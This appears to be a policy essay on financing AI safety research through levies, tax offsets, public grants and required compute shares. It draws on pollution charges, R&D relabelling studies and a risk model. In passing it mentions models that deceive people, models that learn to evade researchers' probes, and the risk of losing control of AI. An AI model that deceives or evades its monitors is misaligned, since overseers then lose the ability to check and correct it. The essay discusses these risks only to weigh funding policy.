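No government has tried a safety offset on an AI lab, but there is evidence on tax breaks for research in general. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?*, a review from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, concludes that these tax breaks raise research spending but appear to affect innovation much less.

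A safety credit could easily have the same result. US incentives mostly pay for inputs, as SIEPR notes, so a company gets the money whether or not its research discovers anything. Labs might also compete for the same few safety researchers. If salaries rose by 10 percent and the number of researchers stayed the same, safety spending would go up without any more safety research.

Most studies of research credits look at how much research companies do in total, while a safety credit is meant to change what they research. Evidence from car makers is more relevant. Aghion and co-authors (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, used patents to track car companies' research across 80 countries. When companies faced higher fuel prices (including tax), they filed more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and fewer on combustion engines.

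Companies that had done more clean research tended to do more of it later. If labs behave the same way, a safety credit would have the most effect at labs that already have strong safety teams, and an early credit could help more than a late one.

The car evidence shows that prices can redirect research, but a tax probably could not move money from capability to safety as easily. Expensive fuel makes drivers want electric cars, so a company that invents a better battery can sell it. Most AI customers would not notice a better method for detecting deception in future models. An electric car also replaces a petrol car, whereas safety research usually accompanies a more capable model.

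### Sweden's refunded pollution charge

Sweden charges for pollution without taking money from the industry as a whole. In 1992 it introduced a high charge on nitrogen oxides, gases from burning fuel that contribute to acid soils. The government returns the money to the plants that pay it, according to how much energy they produce, as the OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* explains. The charge applies to boilers, engines and turbines that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year, and has been 50 kronor per kilogram since 2008, according to the IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge*.

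Suppose two plants produce the same amount of energy. One emits 20,000 kilograms and pays 1 million kronor, while the other emits 60,000 kilograms and pays 3 million. Each gets back 2 million, half of the total, so the cleaner plant gains 1 million and the dirtier one loses 1 million. Both still have a reason to cut emissions, but neither has to produce less energy to avoid the charge.

The IEA says that the charge encouraged plants to reduce emissions per unit of energy as far as possible. Sweden also had ordinary pollution rules, so every improvement can't be attributed to the charge alone.

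Sterner and Höglund, in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, analyse the theory behind such schemes. The number of companies matters a great deal. If one of the two plants emits a kilogram less, it saves 50 kronor, but the fund also shrinks by 50 kronor and the plant loses half of that. In general:

saving from cutting one unit = charge × (1 − company's share of the refunds)

Each of 100 equal plants keeps 99 percent of the saving, but each of three equal AI labs would keep only two-thirds. A lab with 60 percent of the market would keep 40 percent, so the charge would affect the largest lab least.

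A levy could charge labs for the risk their models create and return the money in proportion to their sales. A lab of average risk would get back about as much as it paid, so the levy would have little effect on the cash it has to spend. However, the levy would raise no money for displaced workers and would do little to slow the industry.

A simpler version would collect an ordinary revenue levy and return it to labs in proportion to their safety spending. Suppose the example lab and a rival each pay $2.5bn into a fund. If the example lab spends $2bn on safety and the rival spends $1bn, the example lab gets back $3.33bn and the rival $1.67bn.

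At these levels, the next dollar of safety spending would bring the example lab about 56 cents and the rival about $1.11, so the rival would profit from spending on almost anything that counted as safety research, however useless. If the two labs shared $2bn instead of $5bn, the same dollar would bring the example lab 22 cents and the rival 44 cents, and neither would profit from useless spending.

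### Paying for safety work or charging for risk

An offset pays for inputs, such as salaries and chips. To run it, the government needs to know what counts as safety research and how much a lab spent on it, but not how dangerous any model is. To tell whether the offset increased safety spending, the government also needs an estimate of what the lab would have spent without it.

This simple offset gives labs more for expensive work than for effective work. Suppose two methods remove the same danger, one costing $200m and the other $20m. Without an offset, choosing the cheaper method saves the lab $180m. If the lab can deduct half of the cost from its levy, the saving falls to $90m. The lab should still choose the cheaper method, but it has less reason to look for it.

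Sweden's charge depends on measured harm, so a plant pays less if it emits less, whether it bought an expensive filter or adjusted its boiler. Sweden made this possible by requiring continuous monitoring of emissions. An equivalent charge on AI would need a reliable measure of danger and a price for each unit of it.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. A charge equal to the average harm would be $1bn a year. If experts' estimates of that chance ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the charge could be anything from $100m to $10bn. The lab would barely notice the lowest charge, but the highest would be twice its normal surplus.

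Some harms are easier to count. Avi-Yonah (2025), in *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests using tax incentives against copyright infringement and "hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A government could test models for false statements every month and adjust each lab's tax based on the results. But labs already have commercial reasons to reduce these errors, and a lab could lower its tax while neglecting research into whether future models might escape human control.

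Eyal and Arbel's recapture doesn't require estimating the chance of a failure in advance, because the lab pays only after one happens. That could work for a serious but limited accident. But the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed the lab's assets, and the payment would come too late to prevent it. Managers who expect to leave before a failure happens may also give the penalty little weight.

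Charging for measured risk can discourage labs from looking for it. If the example lab's charge rose by $500m because its own tests showed that a model could help build a biological weapon, the lab would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Independent testers would reduce this problem if the lab could not choose them or limit what they saw. An offset for testing avoids the problem because the lab gets the same money whatever the tests find.

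## Could a tax office tell safety work from capability work?

An offset gives a lab a reason to call more of its work safety research. If the example lab relabeled 1 percent of its capability budget, or $250m, as safety research without changing the work, an offset worth half of qualifying spending would cut its levy by $125m. To prevent this, a tax office would need a definition of safety research that its auditors could apply to each project.

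### A draft definition

The closest existing definitions come from proposals to limit the compute that labs spend on capability research. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their projects to get around it, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. They point out that the simplest way to meet both aims is to count everything a lab does as capability work.

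An offset can't go that far, because there would be nothing left to reward. But it can borrow the rule that doubtful work counts as capability research. Suppose a law let a project qualify only if:

- its purpose is to reduce a serious harm named in the law, such as loss of control over a model or help with biological weapons;
- the lab expects it to make models at most slightly more capable;
- no law, contract or customer already requires it.

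The condition about purpose is weak by itself, because the lab writes its own project descriptions. The distinction therefore depends mostly on the condition about capability, which is also the hardest to check. That condition matters for more than tax revenue, since Gan finds that committing early to safety research costs little unless the research also advances capability.

### Three borderline projects

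Suppose the example lab now counts three projects as capability research. It spends $300m on training models to follow instructions, $100m on interpretability research that also improves training, and $100m on hacking tests that also serve as product quality checks.

To train a model to follow instructions, a lab typically asks people to compare pairs of answers and then trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The lab could argue that this is safety research because a model that misunderstands its instructions can do serious damage. But people tend to prefer answers from a more capable model, so this training also rewards capability.

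Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how distinct safety work is from capability work. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as maths and medicine, into one capability score per model. Then they measured the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the rankings were identical, and zero would mean they were unrelated.

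The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by another model, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. By this measure, the two alignment benchmarks tracked capability about as closely as ordinary capability benchmarks tracked one another (67.5 percent on average). Their correlations with training compute were almost the same, which suggests that a lab could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

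This is good evidence against counting instruction training as safety research, though it compares finished models and doesn't show what any particular project did to them. The models are also far weaker than today's. Ren and colleagues also could not easily predict which safety benchmarks would track capability. That may be more troubling for a tax office, because an official who reads a convincing project description could easily be wrong.

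The interpretability project is harder to classify. Suppose its researchers, while looking for the parts of a model that become active when it deceives people, discover which training examples teach it nothing. If dropping those examples made the lab's $20bn of annual capability compute 1 percent more productive, the discovery would be worth about $200m a year, twice the cost of the project. The lab would have strong reason to fund such work without an offset, so there is a good case for excluding it.

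But nobody knew about the discovery when the project began. If auditors judge the project by its plan, the lab gets a subsidy for work that pays for itself. If they judge it by its results, the researchers have a reason to keep quiet about anything useful they find. A compromise would let the lab claim only the percentage of the project that was for safety, but that percentage would be little more than the lab's opinion. At 60 percent, the lab would save $30m.

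Hacking tests show whether a model could help a criminal break into a computer network. A security company can use the same tests to decide whether the model is good enough to buy. Safety funders have paid for such tests. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported new capability benchmarks, and the British and American governments' AI institutes used several of them to test models before release. It reasoned that nobody can judge the danger of a model without knowing what it can do.

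Testing a model doesn't change it, but a lab can also train a model on the same tasks, which makes the test a tool for capability research. Under the draft definition, a hacking test would qualify if the lab used it only to measure the model and if the test went beyond what the law and the lab's customers already required. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires some testing, so perhaps only a small part of the $100m would count.

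| Project | Under the draft definition | What the lab saves if it wins the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training, $300m | Does not qualify | $150m |
| Interpretability that improves training, $100m | Does not qualify if the benefit was expected | $50m |
| Hacking tests, $100m | Qualifies only for extra tests that don't feed into training | Up to $50m |

Winning all three arguments would save the lab $250m and bring its offset to the $1.25bn cap, which limits how much it can gain from relabelling. If required safety spending did not qualify for the offset, the lab would start further below the cap and could save up to $650m by relabelling.

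### Chinese firms and the research threshold

The best measurement of relabelling comes from a Chinese tax break for high-tech firms. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Large firms could pay 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent if they spent at least 3 percent of their sales revenue on research. The threshold was 4 percent for medium firms and 6 percent for small ones.

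Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and a research budget of 20 million, which is 10 million short of the threshold. If it spends another 10 million on research, its profit falls to 90 million and its tax to 13.5 million. It keeps 76.5 million, slightly more than the 75 million it would have kept otherwise. If it instead reports 10 million of office costs as research, it keeps 85 million.

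Many firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold for their size. Chen and colleagues estimate that in 2011 the tax break raised reported research by 25 percent among large firms in the affected range, 17 percent among medium firms and 10 percent among small ones.

To find out how much of this was real, the researchers looked at other administrative expenses, such as office salaries and travel, which appear in the same part of a Chinese firm's accounts as research. For large firms, these expenses dropped suddenly at the threshold by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. The researchers found no drop at the thresholds that applied to firms of other sizes.

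They then modelled how firms choose between doing research and relabelling, and fitted the model to the tax data. It implies that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. This estimate doesn't independently confirm the drop in office costs, because the model was fitted partly to that drop. Chen and colleagues also note that some firms may really have moved money from administration to research, or begun to record research they had previously missed.

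The firms did this despite a special audit for entry to the programme. They could not easily invent purchases, because the tax authorities had invoices from their suppliers, but they could more easily relabel money they had really spent. A lab would be in a similar position, since a cloud company's invoice shows that the lab rented chips but not whether it used them to look for deception or to train a better coding model.

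If the same proportion applied to the example lab, its reported safety spending could rise while its real safety spending fell. Suppose an offset led the lab to report $2.5bn of safety research instead of $2bn. If 24.2 percent of the $2.5bn were relabelled, the real amount would be about $1.9bn. The Chinese figure comes from manufacturers facing a different incentive, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't predict how much AI labs would relabel.

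A threshold makes relabelling more tempting for a company just below it. If lawmakers cut the levy from 5 to 3 percent for any lab with a safety share of at least 8 percent, the example lab could save $1bn by relabelling $160m, or 0.64 percent, of its capability research. Chen and colleagues nevertheless find that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit where relabelling is common, because the government can concentrate its audits on the few firms that apply. That advantage would mostly disappear for AI, because there are only a few large labs to audit anyway.

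### The UK apprenticeship levy

Britain's apprenticeship levy, introduced in 2017, is closer to a levy with an offset. Employers pay 0.5% of their pay bill above £3m and can spend the money on approved apprenticeships. A company with a pay bill of £20m owes £85,000 (0.5% × £17m). If it already spends that much on courses for its managers and gets them approved as apprenticeships, it recovers the whole levy without training anyone new.

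The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, warned in June 2016 that many employers would do this. It says later reports by the National Audit Office and the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, confirmed its fears. According to the think tank EDSK, the audit office found that the government recognised some employers were using apprenticeships to replace training they would have provided without public money.

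It is unclear how much of the money this accounts for. The levy raised £2.7bn in its first full year, according to EDSK's *Runaway training*. EDSK counted £551m spent on rebadged management training and professional courses for experienced staff, and Tes, an education magazine, reported EDSK's claim that £1.2bn in total had gone to "fake apprenticeships". But EDSK was campaigning to change the levy, and its total depends on which courses it considers fake. Even a poor apprenticeship may have been new training, since an experienced manager might have taken the course only because the levy paid for it.

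The CIPD later surveyed more than 2,000 organisations and concluded that the levy encouraged employers to rebadge existing staff training, as FM Business Daily's *New research highlights need to reclaim apprenticeships for young people* (2024) reports. The survey supports the view that relabelling was widespread, but it does not measure what share of spending was relabelled. Comparing employers just above and below the threshold would not help much either, because a company with a pay bill of £3.1m owes only £500 and has little reason to change its training.

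The UK government's *Levy paying employer decisions and accounting for prior learning* describes interviews with 30 employers, 25 training providers and 25 apprentices about whether employers spent levy money on new recruits or existing staff, and whether anyone took account of what apprentices already knew. A possible equivalent safeguard for AI would be to ask what a safety project adds to work the lab had already done, though this is much harder to establish for research than for a bookkeeping course.

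The temptation was stronger in Britain in one respect, because an employer could recover every pound it spent on approved training, up to what it had paid in, while the example lab would recover only half. But a lab's research is harder for an outsider to understand than a management course, and far more money is at stake for each company.

### Logs, auditors and published results

Compute logs would make some kinds of relabelling much harder. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, the record of a research job would include its code and datasets and link to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For a job that runs an existing model, the log would also show whether the output fed into training. An auditor could catch a lab that claimed a hacking test as safety research and then trained its next model on the test's outputs.

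The project descriptions that Dean and Larsen want labs to publish would also help, since larger projects would be more likely to be among the 30 or so chosen. If a tenth of the compute that a lab claimed for safety were really for capability research, the chance of choosing at least one relabelled project would be about 96 percent:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 2 percent were relabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent, but the example lab would save just $12m by relabelling that much of its safety compute. The sample helps only if the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise a capability project. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the descriptions first in the safety framework that California requires, then moving them to financial reports or another channel where a false statement has more serious legal consequences.

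Logs also don't cover the $0.8bn that the example lab spends on safety salaries and other non-compute costs, so auditors would need staff records too. A lab that claims a simple offset wants the tax office to see all of its safety compute, so the search for hidden chips that Lifland considers essential to a slowdown would matter less here, unless the reward depended on safety's share of all research. A lab could then raise that share by hiding capability compute.

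Outside auditors could look beyond the logs, but they would need access to a lab's private information. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had such access for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. A tax audit would need similar access for hundreds of projects every year, at companies that might be less cooperative when their tax bill depended on the result.

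Auditors may also approve too much. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a plan under which labs would have to persuade auditors that a model was safe before releasing it. He expects that without clear principles, and under pressure not to slow AI down, auditors would give dangerous development a "stamp of approval". Deciding what a project was for is easier than deciding whether a model is safe, but an auditor whom the lab chooses and pays still has a reason to be generous in doubtful cases.

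Penalties can make up for limited auditing. Suppose the example lab saves $50m by relabelling $100m of research and has a one in five chance of being caught. If it then has to repay the $50m, it also needs to face a fine of at least $200m before relabelling stops being worthwhile on average:

0.8 × $50m = 0.2 × $200m

A fine of four times the tax saved would be reasonable for a lab that falsified its records, but harsh for one that made an honest mistake about the interpretability project. Labs might respond by not claiming borderline work.

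Lawmakers could also require labs to publish the research they claim for, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for its credit. Other researchers could then judge whether it was about safety, and rival labs could use it. But publication would come after the tax year, and some work is dangerous to publish. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) points out that the skills that let a model find and fix weaknesses in software also help attackers exploit them. A lab that found a new weakness in its own defences should probably tell other labs and the government before it tells the public.

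Paying for results would avoid the question of what a project was for. The government could offer $100m for a method that detects 95 percent of a model's lies on a secret test, without needing to know what the method cost to develop. The difficulty is finding tests that reward safety work rather than capability work. If the government had paid for higher scores on MT-Bench, a lab could probably have collected the money by training a bigger model.

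*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research group FAR.AI of a meeting of nearly 200 people, describes other weaknesses in current measurements. Models can learn to evade the probes researchers use to read their internal states, and some tests give a model only a fraction of the compute it would have in real use. A prize for passing such a test could reward a lab for a method that fails when it is needed. Prizes may work better for narrow problems with clear answers, such as removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model, than for controlling systems more capable than their testers.

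### A narrow list or a broad one

Instead of judging each project, a tax office could use a list of work that qualifies. If the list includes a standard test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, an auditor only has to check that the lab ran the test and how much it cost. A lab would find it hard to pass off a coding project as that test.

A narrow list would also influence what labs study, because the offset would halve the cost of listed research only. A manager might move people from a promising new idea to a listed method known to be outdated. A list written in 2020 would almost certainly have left out AI control, which studies whether safeguards still work when a model tries to get around them. Researchers made it a distinct field only a few years later.

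A broad definition would leave room for new ideas, but would also lead to more relabelling. Thinking Machines, an AI lab, calls its list of topics for safety grants "non-exhaustive on purpose". It can leave the list open because each grant is worth at most $50,000 in computing credits, and it can turn down applications that look weak. A tax office has to pay every claim that meets the legal definition, and the example lab's claim would be worth $1bn.

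Britain has had trouble setting the right range of training for its apprenticeship levy to fund. In September 2024, more than eight years after the CIPD's warning, the government announced that employers would have to pay for more of their master's-level apprenticeships themselves, according to Skills England's *Evidence on defunding of level 7 apprenticeships* (2026). Learning and Work Institute's *Flex and match* (2025) proposed widening the range by letting employers spend up to 15 percent of their levy money on other approved qualifications for the first three years, 30 percent for the next three and 50 percent after that.

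A safety offset could use a similar limit. Most of a lab's claim would have to be for research on a list, but up to 15 percent could be for unlisted research that the lab described and defended to an expert panel. For the example lab, that would be $300m of its $2bn claim. If all of that turned out to be relabelled capability research, the public would lose $150m. In return, a new line of safety research could get support before officials had a category for it.

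The panel could add successful ideas to the list each year and remove work that had become routine. In AI, eight years would be far too long to wait for a correction to the list. But many of the people qualified to sit on the panel work for the labs or might want to, and any lab that had built a large team around a listed method would have a reason to keep that method on the list.

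## Would public safety funding or a required compute share do more?

An offset lets labs choose their own safety research and leaves the tax office to check it. A government could instead spend the levy's proceeds on safety research outside the labs, or require every lab to use a minimum share of its compute for safety. Public grants avoid most disputes about what a lab calls safety research, but outside researchers may lack the models and chips they need. A required share keeps the work inside the labs, where the models are, but it brings back much of the difficulty of checking what labs count as safety research.

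### How much is safety worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated how much society should spend to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person:

1% × $10m = $100,000

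This sum is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, spreading the sum over that time gives $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

The 5 percent figure assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would justify spending about 0.5 percent of GDP. Jones's full model allows for spending that removes only part of the risk, and in most of his scenarios it justifies at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight given to future generations. But according to Quality Digest, the right amount was zero in about a third of the scenarios, because the risk was negligible or spending would not reduce it.

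One percent of US GDP is around $300bn a year, or 150 times the example lab's safety budget. A 3 percent revenue levy would raise that much only if AI companies had annual sales of $10 trillion. Jones's estimate is a good argument for spending far more than labs do now, but it doesn't show that researchers could use $300bn a year well.

Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research. He sees the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races because it expects the others to race whatever it does. A chip tax that paid for outside research would add safety work without relying on any lab to weaken its own position in the race.

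### Would labs do less themselves?

Crowding out happens when public money replaces private spending. Suppose the example lab pays a 5 percent revenue levy of $2.5bn and the government spends all of it on outside safety research. If the lab keeps its own safety budget at $2bn, total safety spending rises to $4.5bn. If its managers cut $1bn of discretionary safety research to help pay the levy, the total still rises to $3.5bn. The net effect on safety is then positive if a dollar spent outside the lab does more than 40 percent as much good as a dollar spent inside it ($1bn ÷ $2.5bn).

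Grants could also buy more safety research than an offset for the same public money. An offset of half the lab's safety spending could cost the public $1.25bn and produce at most $0.5bn of new research. The same $1.25bn in grants would pay for $1.25bn of outside research, so grants would do more unless a dollar of outside research was worth less than 40 cents of research inside the lab. Unlike an offset, though, grants would not discourage a lab from cutting its own safety work in a bad year.

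A levy that funds outside safety research might lead a lab to do less of its own, because the lab has less cash and its managers can use a public institute's work on deception in models as an excuse. But outside research can also make the lab's own research more worthwhile. If a university team invents a promising way to detect lies, a lab has a new reason to pay for testing it on its best model.

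Some studies of public funding in other fields have found that it replaces private research, and others that it increases it. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed decades of studies and found that about a third reported public money replacing private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. Much of that public money paid for work inside the companies, often for defence. A levy would take money from the labs and give it to someone else, so it may not produce the same increase in private spending.

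In Britain, a compulsory levy recently replaced a system that let gambling companies choose how much to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Companies had to give something, but some gave as little as £1 a year. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings. The government expected the levy to raise about £100m a year, with half for treatment, 30 percent for prevention and 20 percent for research.

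The voluntary system had raised roughly £50m a year. If gambling companies stopped all of those payments, each pound of levy would add only about 50p. The government accepted this because it also wanted funding that was predictable and independent of the industry. Researchers paid from a compulsory levy don't have to worry about offending gambling companies, as charities that rely on the companies' gifts do.

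AI labs also make voluntary payments of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27m fund for outside alignment research whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The fund has announced its first 60 grants. A levy that paid for such a fund might end these gifts, but the loss would be small because the whole fund is worth less than 2 percent of the example lab's annual safety spending.

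The larger risk is to the research that labs do themselves. The gambling levy is poor evidence about that risk because the payments it replaced mostly went to outside bodies. The levy is also too new to show whether research has since improved.

Governments can also crowd out their own spending. If a government already gives $200m a year to AI safety from general taxation, it could withdraw that money once the levy begins and still claim to spend every dollar of the levy on safety. Lawmakers who want additional research would need to protect the existing budget as well as earmark the levy revenue.

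### Models and chips that outsiders lack

The usual objection to outside research is that the most important safety work needs the newest models and a lot of compute. Outside researchers are indeed short of compute. The Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1m and dedicated compute, and Amazon Web Services promised it up to £5m in cloud credits. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that supports the project, says the credits enable "technical experiments beyond typical academic reach", but they are worth less than 1 percent of the example lab's yearly spending on safety compute.

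But a levy could largely solve this problem. The example lab spends $1.2bn a year on safety compute, and a $2.5bn levy would pay for about twice as much if outsiders paid similar prices. They would probably pay more, because labs can negotiate discounts on large orders.

Funding alone would not give outsiders access to labs' private models. Without a lab's permission, outsiders can develop theory and study open-weight models, but they can't test a model that the lab uses only internally, inspect that model's training data, or try a safer training method on the lab's next large model. If the main danger comes from systems that labs use to automate their own research, outsiders may not see those systems until long after the risky period has begun.

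A levy law could require labs to give approved researchers access, much as Anthropic shared unpublished evidence with METR. This would make outside grants considerably more useful. It would also increase the number of people who could leak or steal a model. A lab could fairly refuse some requests because of that risk, but it could also cite the risk to avoid an awkward request.

Labs could also cover part of the levy by providing compute. AI Futures Project suggests something similar in its plan for compulsory safety compute, which would let a lab meet its obligation by donating chips to outside safety nonprofits. A lab with customers waiting for more capacity might well prefer to pay cash.

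Outside researchers can publish results that embarrass a lab without risking their jobs. Their work is also more likely to reach every lab, including those with weak safety teams. Public funding therefore looks most useful for independent testing and for methods that all labs can use, and least useful for work on a lab's unreleased models.

### How large a share?

Bengio and co-authors (2024), in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the example lab's $27bn research budget would be $9bn, four and a half times what it now spends on safety. If the total budget stayed the same, capability research would fall from $25bn to $18bn. The comparison is rough because the proposed third includes work on ethical use, which goes beyond safety research as defined here.

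AI Futures Project's proposal for compute goes much further. In its example, a lab must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it makes public, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The project would start with a lower safety minimum, such as 5 percent of all compute, and raise it once the rules worked. The table applies both versions to the example lab and assumes that the 5 percent minimum takes chips only from capability research.

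| Use of compute | Now | 5 percent safety minimum | 70 and 25 percent minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $12.0bn | $12.0bn | $23.2bn |
| Safety research | $1.2bn | $1.7bn | $8.3bn |
| Capability research | $20.0bn | $19.5bn | $1.7bn |

The low minimum would raise the lab's safety compute by 38 percent and barely affect capability research. The high minimums would cut capability compute by 92 percent. AI Futures Project intends this cut because it wants to slow the most advanced development. It is confident about taking such steps once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to start earlier. For now, it recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

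To enforce the minimum, auditors would mostly check that a lab had published the research, rather than judge whether each project was about safety. A lab that secretly used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so cheating would be unprofitable even without an agreed definition of safety research.

If a lab had to publish all its code, though, it might run its safety experiments on old or simplified systems to protect its secrets, and it would then learn less about the models that matter. AI Futures Project would therefore let labs withhold some details, such as code that reveals how a model is built, with an auditor's approval. But each exception also makes it easier to hide capability research.

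A law that fixed the safety share at its present level would also stop a lab from cutting safety research first when a levy left it short of cash. Under a 5 percent revenue levy, the example lab's safety budget would then fall by about $0.19bn instead of $1bn.

The United States does not require AI labs to devote a share of their compute to safety. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, make a dedicated team responsible for the controls, hire an outside auditor and form an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House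 AI safety accord*).

The accord sets no share for safety research. The companies that signed it already followed several of its practices, so it probably adds little to their safety spending. But it leaves room for future "laws or regulations", and if one of those set a share, the auditors and board committees could help check compliance.

### Who should give up the chips?

A lab that has to do more safety research must take the compute from customers or from capability research. Gan models this choice for a single lab whose compute a regulator controls. The model starts from the split mentioned earlier, with 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

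The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of this danger builds up with every month that a powerful model is in use. The rest comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. The rate at which the lab learns depends on its safety share:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The rate is 1 at a 5 percent share and only about 1.21 at a 10 percent share. The fixed half represents lessons that need no dedicated compute, such as those from studying models already in use.

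The regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the lab.

Suppose first that customers give up the chips. Capability research stays on schedule, but customers get less service. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.23 percent uses up the whole allowance:

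1 − √(35.23 ÷ 45) ≈ 11.5%

Safety research then gets 14.77 percent of the lab's compute, about three times as much as before.

If the chips come from capability research instead, better models arrive later. Each percentage point of compute moved delays the finish by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level of capability, but it also keeps the lab at each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time at each level, and a point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from customers.

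Delay also hurts customers, so this doesn't settle the matter. Once the lab reaches the final level of capability, it no longer needs capability research, and the chips used for that research can serve customers. Customers would miss a large improvement during a delay if they could use all of those chips, but would lose much less if they could not use any more compute than before. The table shows how much danger each source of chips removes per unit of service lost, starting from the 14.77 percent safety share.

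| Share of compute customers can use after the finish | Chips from customers | Chips from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45 percent | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking chips from customer use is as good as taking them from capability research when customers could use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the finish. If customers could use more than that, the chips should come from customer use, and if they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

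The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, so it is not a general rule. If the lab starts with more than 64 percent of its compute in capability research, the compute should come from that research, however much customers could use later, because each percentage point taken from such a large share causes less delay. The example lab is just below this level, at 60 percent, and Anthropic may be above it, judging by its accounts.

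The threshold also depends on how quickly the value customers place on extra service falls. If it falls more slowly than Gan assumes, the threshold can drop to 42.9 percent, and customers should contribute even if they could use no more compute afterwards. If it falls faster, the threshold can rise above 100 percent, so capability research should always contribute.

### From 75 to 51 percent

In Gan's model, keeping safety research at 14.77 percent of compute throughout cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. Better timing lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. The best schedule he found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Starting early helps because the safety knowledge gained protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and because diverting compute takes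 less from customers when models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

These percentages are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, which used it in a worked example and stressed how uncertain it was. The same example gives a risk of about 40 percent under careful regulation. Gan treats that lower risk as the result of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that his model reproduces it. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, so the fall to 51 percent is not evidence that it does.

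Different inputs change the result sharply. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the risk only from 97.9 percent at full speed to 96.8 percent. The starting risk is higher here because the lab's original 5 percent safety share also achieves less. The model therefore can't establish whether a law that tripled safety compute would be one of the best policies available or close to useless.

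Gan also considers spillovers, meaning safety research that makes models more capable. The direct harm is small if each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. The constant 14.5 percent share then leaves a risk of 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent without spillovers.

The larger loss comes from requiring too little safety research. When safety research also advances capability, taking chips from capability research causes less delay, and customers lose less service. A regulator who knew this could require more safety research within the same service limit and lower the risk by another 5.4 points. Other kinds of uncertainty about safety research raise the risk by at most 0.15 points under that limit. So auditors may be more useful if they find out how much safety research advances capability than if they estimate how productive it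 is.

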